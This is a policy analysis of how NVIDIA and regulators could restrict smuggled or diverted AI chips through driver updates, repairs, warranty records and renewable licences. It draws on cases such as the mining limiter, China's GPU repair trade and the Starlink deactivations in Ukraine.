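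NVIDIA regularly stops improving the software for old chips, which then get no new features but keep running. NVIDIA's Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations get no new drivers after the 580 series, according to BGR's *Why Nvidia Discontinued Support For Some Of The Most Popular Graphics Cards*. Volta includes the V100, the company's best data-center chip in 2017. KitGuru's *Nvidia drops Maxwell and Pascal support with new Linux 590 branch drivers* says the retired gaming cards will still receive quarterly patches for critical vulnerabilities.

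One downloaded copy can also serve any number of machines. The direct buyer needs a single file for all 125 servers, and the second buyer can use the same file. NVIDIA offers its data-center driver on a public web page, which lists the H100, H800 and A800 among the supported chips. NVIDIA designed the H800 and A800 for the Chinese market. The driver licence lets users redistribute the Linux version as long as they leave the closed-source files unchanged and include the licence.

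To withhold drivers effectively, NVIDIA would have to put new versions behind a login and stop allowing people to redistribute them. Even then, a leak from one permitted customer would supply everyone else. NVIDIA might prevent this by issuing a different update for each chip, since every H100 has its own cryptographic key, but it does not do so with ordinary drivers.

Firmware for the circuit board is less freely available. In *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, H100 users had VBIOS versions too old for confidential computing, and the solution was to get the new version from the server vendor. Owners of a DGX B200 must download firmware by hand from NVIDIA's Enterprise Support Portal. In both cases the supplier deals with a known customer and can refuse. But a working cluster seldom needs this firmware, which limits a regulator's leverage. It needs the driver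 more often, and the driver is public.

### What pushes an operator to update

Security is the most urgent reason to update drivers. The lower part of the driver runs inside the kernel, so a single flaw there can give an attacker control of the whole server. Metzger and colleagues cite a Google count of nine Android flaws that attackers exploited in 2023 to gain extra privileges before a fix existed. Four were in GPU drivers. The count shows that GPU drivers attract skilled attackers, but because it covers phones, it doesn't show how often attackers break into AI clusters.

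NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* sets out how long the company supports each driver branch, a series of releases that share a main version number. NVIDIA starts two production branches a year and supports each for one year, with bug fixes and security updates every quarter. It supports long-term branches for three years, so an operator who wants a stable system can go three years with only minor updates and still follow NVIDIA's advice.

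New programming libraries are another reason to update. Each driver branch supports CUDA up to a certain major version, as NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists:

| Driver branch | Type | Support ends | Newest major version of CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term | June 2026 | 12 |
| R580 | Long-term | June 2028 | 13 |
| R595 | Production | March 2027 | 13 |
| R610 | New features | August 2026 | 13 |

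The limits are less strict than they look because NVIDIA lets a driver run later CUDA releases within the same major version. An operator with R535, for example, can use libraries from anywhere in the CUDA 12 series. An additional compatibility package lets some drivers run even later releases, but it also comes from NVIDIA.

New AI models create only limited pressure to update drivers. A published model is mostly a large file of numbers, plus a fairly short program that uses common libraries. It will run on an old driver as long as those libraries still support the old version of CUDA, and if they don't, a good engineer can often adapt the program. Much of NVIDIA's newest software is also meant for features that older chips lack. For example, Blackwell chips have circuits for arithmetic on four-bit numbers, which an update cannot add to an H100.

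Some functions require new firmware. NVIDIA's *580TRD1 Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a mode in which several customers share one server, each with a protected virtual machine and its own GPU. The H100 and H200 need at least firmware 1.8.0 for this mode. A cloud provider might lose business without it, but a company training its own models on its own servers has little use for it.

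### The GeForce data-center clause

The 2023 proposal for signed drivers cited NVIDIA's driver licence as a precedent. A copy dated 31 December 2017 of the licence for GeForce, NVIDIA's gaming cards, had no rule about data centers. Within days, NVIDIA added a clause under which the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, according to The Register's *Nvidia*, a news report from early January 2018. A top gaming card, the GTX 1080 Ti, cost $699 at the time, while the V100, NVIDIA's data center card, cost more than $9,000. The V100 was much faster, but a research group with a small budget might not need the extra speed.

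NVIDIA told The Register that it wanted to discourage "misuse" of gaming cards in "demanding, large-scale enterprise environments". It said it had not designed the cards for the heat and constant use of a data center. It also said it did not intend to stop researchers who worked on a smaller scale. When the reporter asked what counted as a data center, a spokesperson said there were "many different types". *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers* (Morris, 2018) suggested that NVIDIA allowed blockchain work because it was happy to take short-term sales from a market that many people considered a bubble.

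The driver licence dated 25 February 2025 still bans data-center use, but it no longer includes the blockchain exception. The licence gives NVIDIA considerable contractual power. It ends automatically if the user breaks any of its terms, and the user must then destroy every copy of the software. Users also agree to obey US export rules and to give NVIDIA information it reasonably requests to check their compliance. Someone who knowingly runs smuggled H100s has very probably broken these terms already and lost the right to use the driver, but the driver still works.

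NVIDIA also has limited ways to find violations. The licence includes a notice to Windows users that NVIDIA will collect details of their hardware and operating system during installation, but no such notice for Linux users. In 2018, NVIDIA described its enforcement as working with the user to find an alternative after an unlicensed use was "brought to our attention".

The clause probably mattered most to companies that operate openly. A server maker such as Dell could hardly advertise a GeForce machine for data centers when its customers had no licence to use it there. The direct buyer is also exposed, because it has a known address and a support agreement it could lose. The clause is unlikely to deter a company that hides its cluster from the US government.

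### The mining limiter

In 2021 NVIDIA tried a technical restriction on cryptocurrency miners, who were buying gaming cards in large numbers to mine Ethereum. At that time, Ethereum paid people for winning a race to solve computational puzzles. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), posted on NVIDIA's blog on 18 February, announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would "detect specific attributes of the Ethereum cryptocurrency mining algorithm" and cut mining speed by about half. NVIDIA also launched a separate line of processors for miners. The RTX 3060 went on sale a week after the announcement.

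NVIDIA said it was not slowing down cards that people already had, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. The article argues that limiting those cards would have been unfair and might have led to legal trouble.

The limit first failed after about three weeks because of a mistake by NVIDIA. The company had described the protection as a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up software, but in mid-March it published a driver for developers that removed the limit in some configurations. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes NVIDIA's statement that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". NVIDIA took the file off its website but could not take back the copies people had downloaded.

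NVIDIA then updated the limiter and tied it to new hardware. It wrote in its release notes that the new driver "is required for product shipped starting mid-May", according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*. It also extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which would ship from late May labelled "Lite Hash Rate". In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling again promised that the limit would not affect cards already purchased.

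The second version lasted longer. On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could fully unlock some of the limited cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). This was a little over 11 months after the labelled cards began shipping. Miners had already found ways to recover part of the lost speed, and the limiter was in the end "mostly, if not entirely, circumventable", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022).

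Ethereum stopped using GPUs on 15 September 2022. On 13 October, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that NVIDIA's latest driver no longer contained the limit and that the release notes did not mention the change. PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a similar cryptocurrency and found that the new driver raised the card's speed from 75 million to 103 million hashes a second.

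Limiting AI work through a driver would be harder than limiting Ethereum mining, because every Ethereum miner ran the same published algorithm and the driver could look for one known pattern. AI developers use many different programs, and a limiter would have the same difficulty telling AI work from graphics as a redesigned gaming chip would. A limiter broad enough to catch most training would slow down many innocent users, while developers could evade a narrow one by changing their programs until the driver no longer recognized them.

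But an 11-month delay could be valuable if AI is advancing quickly, and a limit in a data-center chip's signed firmware might last longer than one that relied partly on a gaming driver. The limiter's history doesn't show whether it would. It also doesn't show how owners would react to a new limit on chips they had already bought, because NVIDIA never tried that.

### The RTX 5090D in China

NVIDIA has also sold cards with reduced performance to comply with export rules. The RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China, went on sale on 30 January 2025 for 16,499 yuan, about $2,250. It has the same number of processor cores and the same 32 gigabytes of memory as the ordinary RTX 5090, but its official AI rating is 2,375 trillion operations per second instead of 3,352, according to TechNode's *Nvidia launches China-customized RTX 5090D with 29% reduction in AI performance* (2025).

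The new rating puts the card just under the export limit for gaming cards, a total processing performance of 4,800. NVIDIA's figure counts operations on four-bit numbers and assumes a shortcut that doubles the speed by skipping zeros. Without the shortcut, the card does about 1,188 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that by four, the number of bits in each number, gives a score of about 4,750. The ordinary RTX 5090 scores about 6,700.

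Before the card went on sale, some reports described much harsher restrictions. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* relayed a post by a user of the Chinese forum Chiphell claiming that the card would slow down after three seconds of mining or AI work and would not run together with other cards. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* attributed the limits to the driver or firmware and added that generative AI was apparently unaffected.

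The multi-card lock would be an important precedent, because it would stop people from building clusters while barely affecting gamers. But the evidence for it is one forum user's account of a product that was not yet on sale. Reviewers later ran AI tests on the retail card and its successor, the RTX 5090 D V2. Khan reports in *China Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks Reveal 2% Slower Performance* that the V2 was up to 10% slower on tests with the Llama language models, and attributes this to its smaller memory. These results show that the retail cards could run language models, but they do not rule out a lock that exempts generative AI. The tests also used single cards, so they do not show whether the cards work in clusters.

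The lower AI rating is therefore the only one of these limits that is well established for the card as sold. Nasir noted in *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* that NVIDIA had not explained at launch how the card met the export rules, so it was unclear whether the reduction came from the chip itself or from software. Either way, customers bought a card with a published limit, and NVIDIA did not later reduce the card's performance through an update.

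The RTX 5090 D V2 lost its official route into China for a different reason. Peddie's *Second best not good enough, says China* reports that in May 2026 Chinese customs told logistics companies and card makers it would not approve imports of the card. American limits on a product have little effect in a country that blocks its import.

### The interruption in Russia and Belarus

On 23 October 2024, people in Russia and Belarus found they could not download GeForce drivers. NVIDIA's website showed a firewall message denying them access, and the company's update application did not work either. *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates* (Volokita, 2024) reported the next day that users could still get the files through a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

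By then the downloads were working again. www1.ru's *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* attributed the interruption to a presumed technical error, and NVIDIA did not comment. The episode is weak evidence of what NVIDIA would do under government orders, and one day was too short to harm anyone's computing. But it shows that blocking by country is a poor way to identify customers. The block shut out ordinary gamers in Minsk, while anyone with a VPN could still download drivers, and a sanctioned company with an office in a third country could do so without one.

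### What refusal would cost the direct buyer

Suppose that in December 2026 NVIDIA and the server maker stop giving the direct buyer new drivers, libraries or firmware. The buyer's 1,000 H100s run the R580 driver, and every server works. Suppose also that the buyer does not get copies of the updates from anyone else, since this is the case in which the cutoff would have the most effect.

After a month without updates, the buyer has lost almost nothing. NVIDIA publishes fixes for this driver once a quarter, so the buyer may not have missed any, and the cluster has still done its usual 10^24 operations.

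After a year, the buyer has missed about four rounds of security fixes but can still run programs written for the CUDA 13 series. If only its own staff use the machines, it can keep the cluster off outside networks and patch the driver's open-source modules itself. Two extra engineers at $300,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, or 1.5% of the chips' $40 million purchase price (at $40,000 each). Renting the machines to strangers would become increasingly risky, because the buyer could not patch the driver's closed parts.

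By then, the cluster has probably lost little speed relative to those of permitted customers. New software tends to bring the largest gains soon after a chip's release, while NVIDIA's engineers are still learning to use the hardware well, and the H100 dates from 2022. A buyer with a brand-new type of chip would suffer much more, since the chip's first drivers might be slow or unreliable.

After three years, the damage could be noticeable. Support for R580 will have ended 18 months earlier, in June 2028, and NVIDIA may have moved on to a new major version of CUDA. As a rough comparison, a buyer cut off from updates in mid-2023 would have R535 today. It could still run anything in the CUDA 12 series but would have trouble with programs that require CUDA 13. It would need engineers to adapt those programs, though its existing ones would run as before.

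If updates made other H100s 10% faster each year, a cluster of 1,000 that was refused them would run at 1/1.1^3, or about 75%, of their speed after three years. Its training runs would take a third longer, as if it had lost 250 chips. With gains of 25% a year, it would fall to about half their speed. Gains of 10% seem more realistic for a chip that would by then be seven years old, and even that may be too high.

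These estimates also make it harder to justify refusing many customers. The earlier example assumed that one refused customer in 1,000 was dangerous and that a refusal stopped half of those. If withholding updates stopped only 5% of them, a case of misuse would have to be about 20,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal to justify the refusals, instead of 2,000. A wrongful refusal would also leave an innocent company without security fixes, making it easier to attack, and in some places the law requires suppliers to provide such fixes.

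NVIDIA could reduce that harm by withholding only new features and still supplying security fixes, much as it does for its retired gaming cards. The refused customer would then be safer, but would also have less reason to change its behavior. If the direct buyer got copies of the updates from another customer, it would lose very little even after three years, and broken hardware would give it more trouble.

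## Warranties, repairs and technical support

An owner can copy a driver but can't copy a replacement for a broken circuit board. The companies best equipped to repair hardware are usually the ones that made or sold it, and a government could order them to stop repairing it for particular customers. The effect would depend on how many chips break each year and who else can repair them.

### What a supplier can refuse

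A warranty is a supplier's promise to repair or replace a product that proves defective within a set period. Warranty registration records a product's serial number and its buyer, and some suppliers require it before they will provide service. A support contract, usually paid, gives customers technical help, faster replacements and access to some downloads. Activation is a step, such as entering a code, that must be completed before the product fully works.

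Of these, only activation can affect a chip that is working properly. A customer that lost its registration, support contract and warranty would notice only when a part failed or its engineers had a problem they could not solve.

NVIDIA's support contracts come with a confusingly named "Product Activation Key", which NVIDIA uses to check what service a customer has bought and for which machines. An H100 starts without the key. Support also includes access to NVIDIA's software licensing system, so a customer whose contract ended might have trouble with separately licensed programs, but not with the chips.

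### Who gets a repair

NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) covers DGX, the company's own line of complete AI servers. Customers must buy support with the machine and register it. Once NVIDIA approves a claim, it ships the replacement by the next business day, sometimes before it has the old part back. A customer who does not return the old part within ten days must pay for the new one. The service ends when the machine passes to another party. It excludes damage from repairs by anyone NVIDIA has not authorized, and a customer who opens the original case to make its own repairs loses the support.

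Owners of servers made by companies other than NVIDIA normally take a broken machine to the server maker. NVIDIA's *Product Warranties* lists gaming cards, workstation cards and developer kits, but no data-center GPU boards. Supermicro, an American server maker, gives its warranty only to the original purchaser. For GPU systems, it covers labor for three years but parts for only one. The warranty is void if anyone else repairs the machine or alters its identification markings, and claims require the invoice number and serial number. Supermicro also excludes components from other companies, so the NVIDIA chips inside may need a separate warranty. People in the trade told Reuters that this warranty normally lasts three years (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

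The warranty period may also start before the final owner receives the machine. Under the *General Warranty* of MiTAC, a server maker, the three-year period begins when MiTAC ships the product to an authorized distributor, so a server that spends a year passing between resellers loses a year of coverage. If the invoice is missing, MiTAC can work out the shipping date from the serial number.

Dell is more generous to second owners, who can take over whatever warranty remains by giving Dell the machine's identification number and the previous owner's details. Dell's transfer instructions are mainly for personal computers, and its servers may have different rules. If the machine has moved permanently to another country, Dell transfers the service contract only on request, and only where it offers the same service.

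NVIDIA's gaming cards have the strictest terms. Its *Graphics Cards Warranty Information* covers the first buyer for three years but does not cover anyone who buys a card used. Using a card in a data center voids the warranty, so an owner who violates the data-center clause in the driver licence also loses free repairs.

These terms matter mainly to the direct buyer, since the second buyer often has no warranty to lose and the renter leaves repairs to the cloud provider. Refusing service would therefore mostly affect customers whom suppliers already know, while a government is likely to worry more about unknown customers.

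### How many chips fail for good

A widely repeated estimate is that 9% of AI chips fail each year. It comes from Meta's account of training Llama 3, a large language model, in 2024. Meta used 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, attributing 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Those 220 interruptions equal 1.3% of the number of chips, or about 9% over a year. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed this calculation along with a three-year figure of 27%.

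The calculation is too pessimistic because it treats every interruption as a dead chip. Thousands of chips work in step during training, so a fault in one can stop the whole job even if that chip works again a minute later. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training jobs, cites records from 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of the failures. The others needed more than a restart, but a reset may have been enough for some of them.

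Modern chips can also work around some of their own faults. An H100, for example, can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 855 days of records from a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. The most error-prone part of the GPU hardware was the small processor that handles management tasks. More than 99% of its errors stopped the GPU from working. Rebooting the server fixed the problem, although one recovery took 23 hours. The staff replaced GPUs that repeatedly ran out of spare memory rows.

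*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about owners without official support. The researchers built a cluster entirely from used parts, including 128 V100s, and ran language models on it for a year. They recorded 58 incidents and solved 50 of them with resets. For the other eight, they had to replace five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. One GPU in 128 is a failure rate of 0.8%, but the true rate could easily be as high as 4%, because the estimate is based on a single failure. The researchers had also tested the chips beforehand and discarded the weak ones, so unscreened chips may fail more often.

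H100s may be less reliable than V100s. *Leto* cites a production study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on H100s as on A100s, although newer chips are better at surviving such errors. Data over longer periods also suggest a rate above 0.8%. *SSH-Net* (2026) uses records from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Of its 19,319 GPUs, 22% had an uncorrectable memory error or a failure that cut them off from the server. Goedecke, a software engineer who collected evidence on chip lifespans in 2026, mentions an online comment about a university cluster that had lost less than 20% of its hardware in six years, or under 3.7% a year.

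IBM's figures look much worse. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), the company reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If these rates are for servers, three to six of the direct buyer's servers would fail every month. But a server contains many parts besides GPUs, and its owner can buy most of them, such as power supplies and ordinary memory, from other companies.

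For H100s, a permanent failure rate of 1 to 5% a year seems most plausible, and 9% is a reasonable worst case. Temporary faults are far more common, but operators have learned to work around them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, yet spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training. At that rate, the direct buyer's 125 servers would have an interruption every three or four days.

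### What the direct buyer would lose

Suppose that every supplier refuses to repair or replace the direct buyer's chips, and that the buyer finds no other help. If a share *r* of the working chips fails for good each year, then after *t* years the number left is

1,000 × (1 − *r*)^*t*.

The buyer may also lose the use of some working chips, because the chips are installed in servers of eight. If chips fail at random, the probability that all eight in a server still work is (1 − *r*)^(8*t*).

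| Permanent failures per year | Chips left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Servers with all 8 chips working after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 970 | 951 | 98 of 125 |
| 5% | 950 | 857 | 774 | 36 of 125 |
| 9% | 910 | 754 | 624 | 13 of 125 |

The last column shows why the buyer would want a good technician. At a 5% failure rate, the 857 remaining chips would fill 107 servers if the technician regrouped them, but otherwise only 36 servers would be complete. Moving H100s between servers is delicate work, though much easier than making new ones. The buyer could also run smaller jobs on the incomplete servers.

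The loss comes too slowly to stop a training run already under way. A one-year run would take about ten days longer at a 5% failure rate and 18 days longer at 9%. Over three years, the buyer could still do 93% of its planned work at the lower rate and 87% at the higher one. Losing both repairs and updates would be more serious. If updates made other customers' H100s 10% faster each year, then after three years at a 5% failure rate, the buyer's cluster would have about 64% of the capacity of a fully supported one.

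A buyer who expected a refusal could buy spare chips beforehand. To have 1,000 working chips after three years at a 5% annual failure rate, the buyer would need to start with 1,166, which would cost an extra $6.6 million. Some operators would already have part of that reserve. Cao and colleagues kept 10% more GPUs than they needed, and Cui and colleagues estimated that large systems would need 5 to 20% extra to handle failures even with normal repairs.

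Microsoft ran a data center without repairs in a sealed capsule on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that less than 1% of its servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. The nitrogen inside the capsule may have helped, as may the absence of people who could bump into the equipment. When a server failed, the others took over its work. Microsoft's servers were not AI servers, which run hotter and depend more on one another, but the experiment shows that an operator can plan for years without maintenance.

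Wrongly refusing to replace an innocent customer's chips would do fairly little harm. The supplier could send the replacements once it discovered the mistake, and the customer would have lost a few chips for a few weeks. Wrongly withholding security fixes would be much worse. But because refusals take effect slowly, they would also have less impact on dangerous customers, particularly those who can get repairs elsewhere.

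### The repair trade in China

NVIDIA cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. BNN Bloomberg reported that by July 2025, about a dozen small companies were offering repairs instead, mostly for H100s and A100s. The estimate came from two of these companies, both in Shenzhen. One had repaired gaming cards for 15 years and moved into AI chips in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 a month and had a test room for 256 servers, where it could imitate the conditions in a customer's data center. A second company, which used to rent out GPUs, could repair up to 200 a month.

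The larger business charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800) per chip. Its competitor charged about 10% of the chip's original price. If the direct buyer were in China and had 50 chips fail in its first year, repairing them at the larger business's prices would cost $70,000 to $140,000. This is less than half the cost of one of the engineers it might hire to maintain its drivers.

Together, these two companies could repair up to 8,400 chips a year. If Tavenner's estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is right and 5% fail each year, China needs about 22,500 repairs a year, and these two small firms could handle more than a third of them. The repair figures are maximums from anonymous business owners, and actual output may be well below them.

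Demand for repairs could also be much higher. People in the industry told Reuters that an NVIDIA GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on workload and maintenance. That implies 20 to 50% of chips need work each year. The rate may be this high because it includes minor faults such as worn-out fans. For 450,000 chips, this would mean at least 90,000 repairs a year, probably too many for a dozen small companies to handle. The cost would still be tolerable for an individual owner. At $2,800 each, 500 repairs would cost $1.4 million, or 3.5% of what the direct buyer paid for its chips.

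The repairers replace fans and broken parts and repair circuit boards and memory, but they cannot manufacture a new NVIDIA processor, so a chip whose silicon has failed is useful only for spare parts. If a repairer can fix a share *s* of failed chips, the annual rate of permanent failure falls from *r* to *r*(1 − *s*). Fixing 70% would reduce a rate of 9% to 2.7%, and the owner of 1,000 chips would have 921 left after three years instead of 754.

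NVIDIA told Reuters that only it and its authorized partners can provide the service and support that customers need. It called using restricted products without approved hardware, software and technical support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The economic claim is hard to believe when customers were paying for hundreds of repairs a month. NVIDIA also had a reason to play down smuggling, because members of Congress were proposing that its chips include location tracking.

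The technical part is more plausible for very large clusters and for newer products. A data center with 100,000 chips is much larger than a room that holds 256 servers, and its network and cooling also need expert attention. Chinese buyers were already turning to servers with eight B200s, which sold for more than 3 million yuan (about $420,000). NVIDIA's liquid-cooled systems with 72 GPUs would probably be even harder for an independent workshop to repair. The lever might therefore become stronger as NVIDIA sells more of its chips in complete systems, although repairers who taught themselves to fix H100s may learn to fix these systems too.

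### Warranty claims as a source of leads

The information in a repair request may be more useful to a government than the power to refuse the repair. Someone who makes a claim on a server has to give the maker a serial number, an invoice and a delivery address, which the maker can compare with its sales records. If the maker sold the server to a company in Singapore and an unknown customer in another country makes the claim, the server has changed hands or moved, and the maker can ask how. The comparison fails if someone has altered the serial number.

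A support contract can reveal more, because NVIDIA's DGX terms allow the company to ask for diagnostic data, remote access to the machine and entry to the customer's building. NVIDIA's *References and Guidelines* also requires customers who move equipment to confirm that support is available at the new location. This requirement keeps NVIDIA's records up to date unless a customer lies in writing.

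Large clusters also create many opportunities for mistakes. Suppose an operator has 1,000 diverted chips, of which 50 fail each year. It tells its staff never to contact the manufacturer, but they forget 2% of the time. The chance of at least one warranty claim within a year is then 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The operator might not know that its chips had been diverted, if it bought them from a reseller that lied.

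Letting a warranty pass to a second owner could produce more leads than ending it at the first sale. Supermicro's rule gives a second owner little reason to get in touch, while Dell's gives it a reason to identify itself and name the seller. Dell appears to check at least some of these requests against trade rules. In *warranty and ownership transfer denied*, a 2024 post on Dell's customer forum, a user quoted Dell's reason for rejecting a request: its trade-compliance staff had not answered a screening request within 30 days. One complaint can't show how common this is, but it is an example of a refusal that happened because staff did not complete a check in time.

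An operator who understands the risk of exposure will stop making warranty claims. A successful claim saves it one chip, worth about $40,000, while exposure might cost it a cluster worth $40 million, so claiming makes sense only if the chance of exposure is below 1 in 1,000. If an independent workshop will fix the chip for $2,800, the claim saves only that amount, and the acceptable chance falls to about 1 in 14,000. Careful smugglers should therefore stop providing leads through claims once the first arrests become public, though careless or deceived owners may continue to do so.

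A careful smuggler can also have the original buyer make the warranty claim. That company has a genuine invoice and an approved address, so the server maker will send it a replacement, which it can forward to the real user. To prevent this, the maker could insist that a technician fit the part at the registered address. Doing this for every broken chip would be expensive, but a few random visits might make the arrangement risky.

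An absence of warranty claims can also be suspicious. A customer with 1,000 chips should lose about 30 in three years at a 1% annual failure rate and about 143 at 5%, so a customer that never uses a valid warranty is unusual. It may have sold the servers or shipped them somewhere it shouldn't have. It may also be a bank or a defense contractor that keeps its own spares and does not let outsiders near its machines. The server maker would have to visit to find out.

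## Activation and renewable licences for chips the user owns

An owner whose chips rarely break and who can do without updates has little reason to contact a supplier. A government could change this by requiring that chips have permission to run. The owner would then have to keep renewing that permission with the supplier or a regulator, even if the hardware worked well.

With one-time activation, the product works indefinitely once the owner activates it, so the supplier can block its use only by refusing to allow the activation. A smuggler could have an approved company activate 1,000 chips in an approved country and then ship them elsewhere.

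A recurring sign-in requires the product to contact the supplier's server repeatedly, so the supplier can withdraw permission after granting it. But this needs a network connection, which isolated clusters lack.

A renewable licence avoids this problem because the chip can check it offline. The licence is a signed file that runs out after the chip has done a set amount of work.

The supplier's power depends on what the chip does when no permission arrives. The owner loses only the extras that the permission unlocked if the chip keeps running, but all of its computing if the chip stops. If the direct buyer's H100s stopped when their licences expired, it could lose the use of all of them within weeks. By comparison, three years without updates might leave them at 75% of the speed of other customers' chips, and three years without repairs might leave 857 out of 1,000 working.

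### NVIDIA's licence servers

NVIDIA already sells virtual-GPU software that gradually stops working if it has no licence. The software lets several virtual machines (simulated computers on one server) share a GPU. Companies often use it to give employees remote desktops with good graphics.

Under the licensing system described in NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine borrows a licence over the network when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. A machine that fails to get a licence still starts at full capability. After 20 minutes, the software limits it to 15 frames a second and slows down programs that use CUDA. After 24 hours, the limit drops to three frames a second and CUDA stops working. NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* says these restrictions end once the machine gets a licence.

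Losing CUDA would stop most AI work, so this is a commercial precedent for the kind of refusal a regulator would want. But it would be easy to evade. The 20 minutes start when the virtual machine boots and loads its driver, so a user could presumably keep full speed by restarting before the time runs out. If each restart took five minutes, the user would lose a fifth of the time. That would be very disruptive for an office worker, but an AI developer could automate the restarts.

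NVIDIA also enforces some of its licensing rules only by contract. A company that runs ordinary office applications on a whole GPU may need a licence, but the software doesn't check for one. NVIDIA's status command shows such a machine as licensed even when it has borrowed no licence. Relying on the contract is probably good enough for selling software to companies that fear lawsuits, but it would not stop the second buyer, who can run an H100 with the ordinary data-center driver and never install the virtual-GPU software.

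### The GeForce Experience login

In 2016 NVIDIA also made a login compulsory for GeForce Experience, an application that updates drivers and adjusts game settings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce Experience 3 Beta Over, Get Ready To Log In* reported that the application did nothing until the user signed in with a free NVIDIA account or through Google or Facebook. Users who refused could still download drivers manually, and their graphics cards worked as before.

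NVIDIA had earlier planned a stricter rule, according to CIO's *Nvidia plans to lock Game Ready drivers behind GeForce Experience registration*. Only people who had registered a verified email address would get the drivers NVIDIA tuned for new games, and everyone else would get quarterly releases. That would have made the login more valuable, but an email address is weak evidence of who someone is or where their hardware is.

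NVIDIA dropped the compulsory login when it replaced GeForce Experience in 2024. A spokesperson explained that "your identity isn't essential to this experience", PC Gamer reported in *Nvidia's new desktop app doesn't require you to login*. The new application needs an account only for claiming rewards such as in-game items. The login requirement had annoyed customers for eight years and had given NVIDIA almost no power over how they used their cards.

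### Starlink terminals in Ukraine

A supplier has much more power when a device is useless without the supplier's service. For example, customers of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, own their terminals (small dishes with electronics), but the terminals don't work unless SpaceX's satellites communicate with them.

*How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) explains that Russian troops in Ukraine were using Starlink terminals imported through third countries and registered to front men. By the end of 2025, they were also attaching the terminals to attack drones. In February 2026, SpaceX began deactivating every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a Ukrainian government list.

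The system put the burden of proof on legitimate users. Soldiers registered their terminals through officers in their units, and civilians had to visit a public service center. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine acknowledges in *How to complete Starlink verification* that power cuts had overloaded these centers and that queues formed early in the morning. Verification took up to 48 hours, and users could not check whether their terminal was on the list. The ministry declined to say how users could appeal, but a blocked terminal would work again once its owner had verified it.

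The cutoff seems to have hurt Russian forces. Within days, a source in Ukraine's General Staff reported fewer Russian attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). In August, the Kyiv Independent's *SBU detains alleged Russian agent accused of registering 27 Starlink terminals* (2026) said the restrictions had also helped Ukrainian counterattacks. Ukrainian officials have an interest in reporting success, though. Kolomychenko expected inconvenience and inefficiency, but no collapse of Russian command, because the troops still had radios and fiber-optic cables.

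Russia responded by paying Ukrainians to register terminals, according to Ukraine's security service (SSU). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's security service breaks up two schemes registering Starlink terminals for Russia* (2026) describes a couple who allegedly agreed to do it for $30 per terminal, and a network that allegedly activated 76 with fake passports and the help of an unwitting postal worker. The SSU accuses one man in Dnipro of using other people's personal data to verify more than 1,000. In November, it accused two more men of registering over 160, as Вакаренко (2026) reports in *СБУ викрила двох агентів РФ, які оформили понад 160 Starlink для росіян*. One of them had allegedly set up a company to do this. These allegations cover only the schemes that the SSU found.

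If people will register a terminal for $30, smugglers should easily find someone to sign a licence application for a $40,000 chip. But a supplier that keeps providing a service can correct its mistakes. The SSU says it blocked all the terminals in the Dnipro case and the November cases. If a regulator discovered a false buyer after delivery, it could decline to renew a licensed chip's licence, whereas an ordinary H100 would keep working.

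Permitted users can also lose their service without warning. In October 2026, new speed limits disrupted Starshield, the military version of Starlink, and forced Ukrainian units to cancel missions before service resumed within days. According to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*, Elon Musk said that the US government decided on such limits, while US officials denied ordering them. A regulator that could stop chips from working might cause similar damage by mistake.

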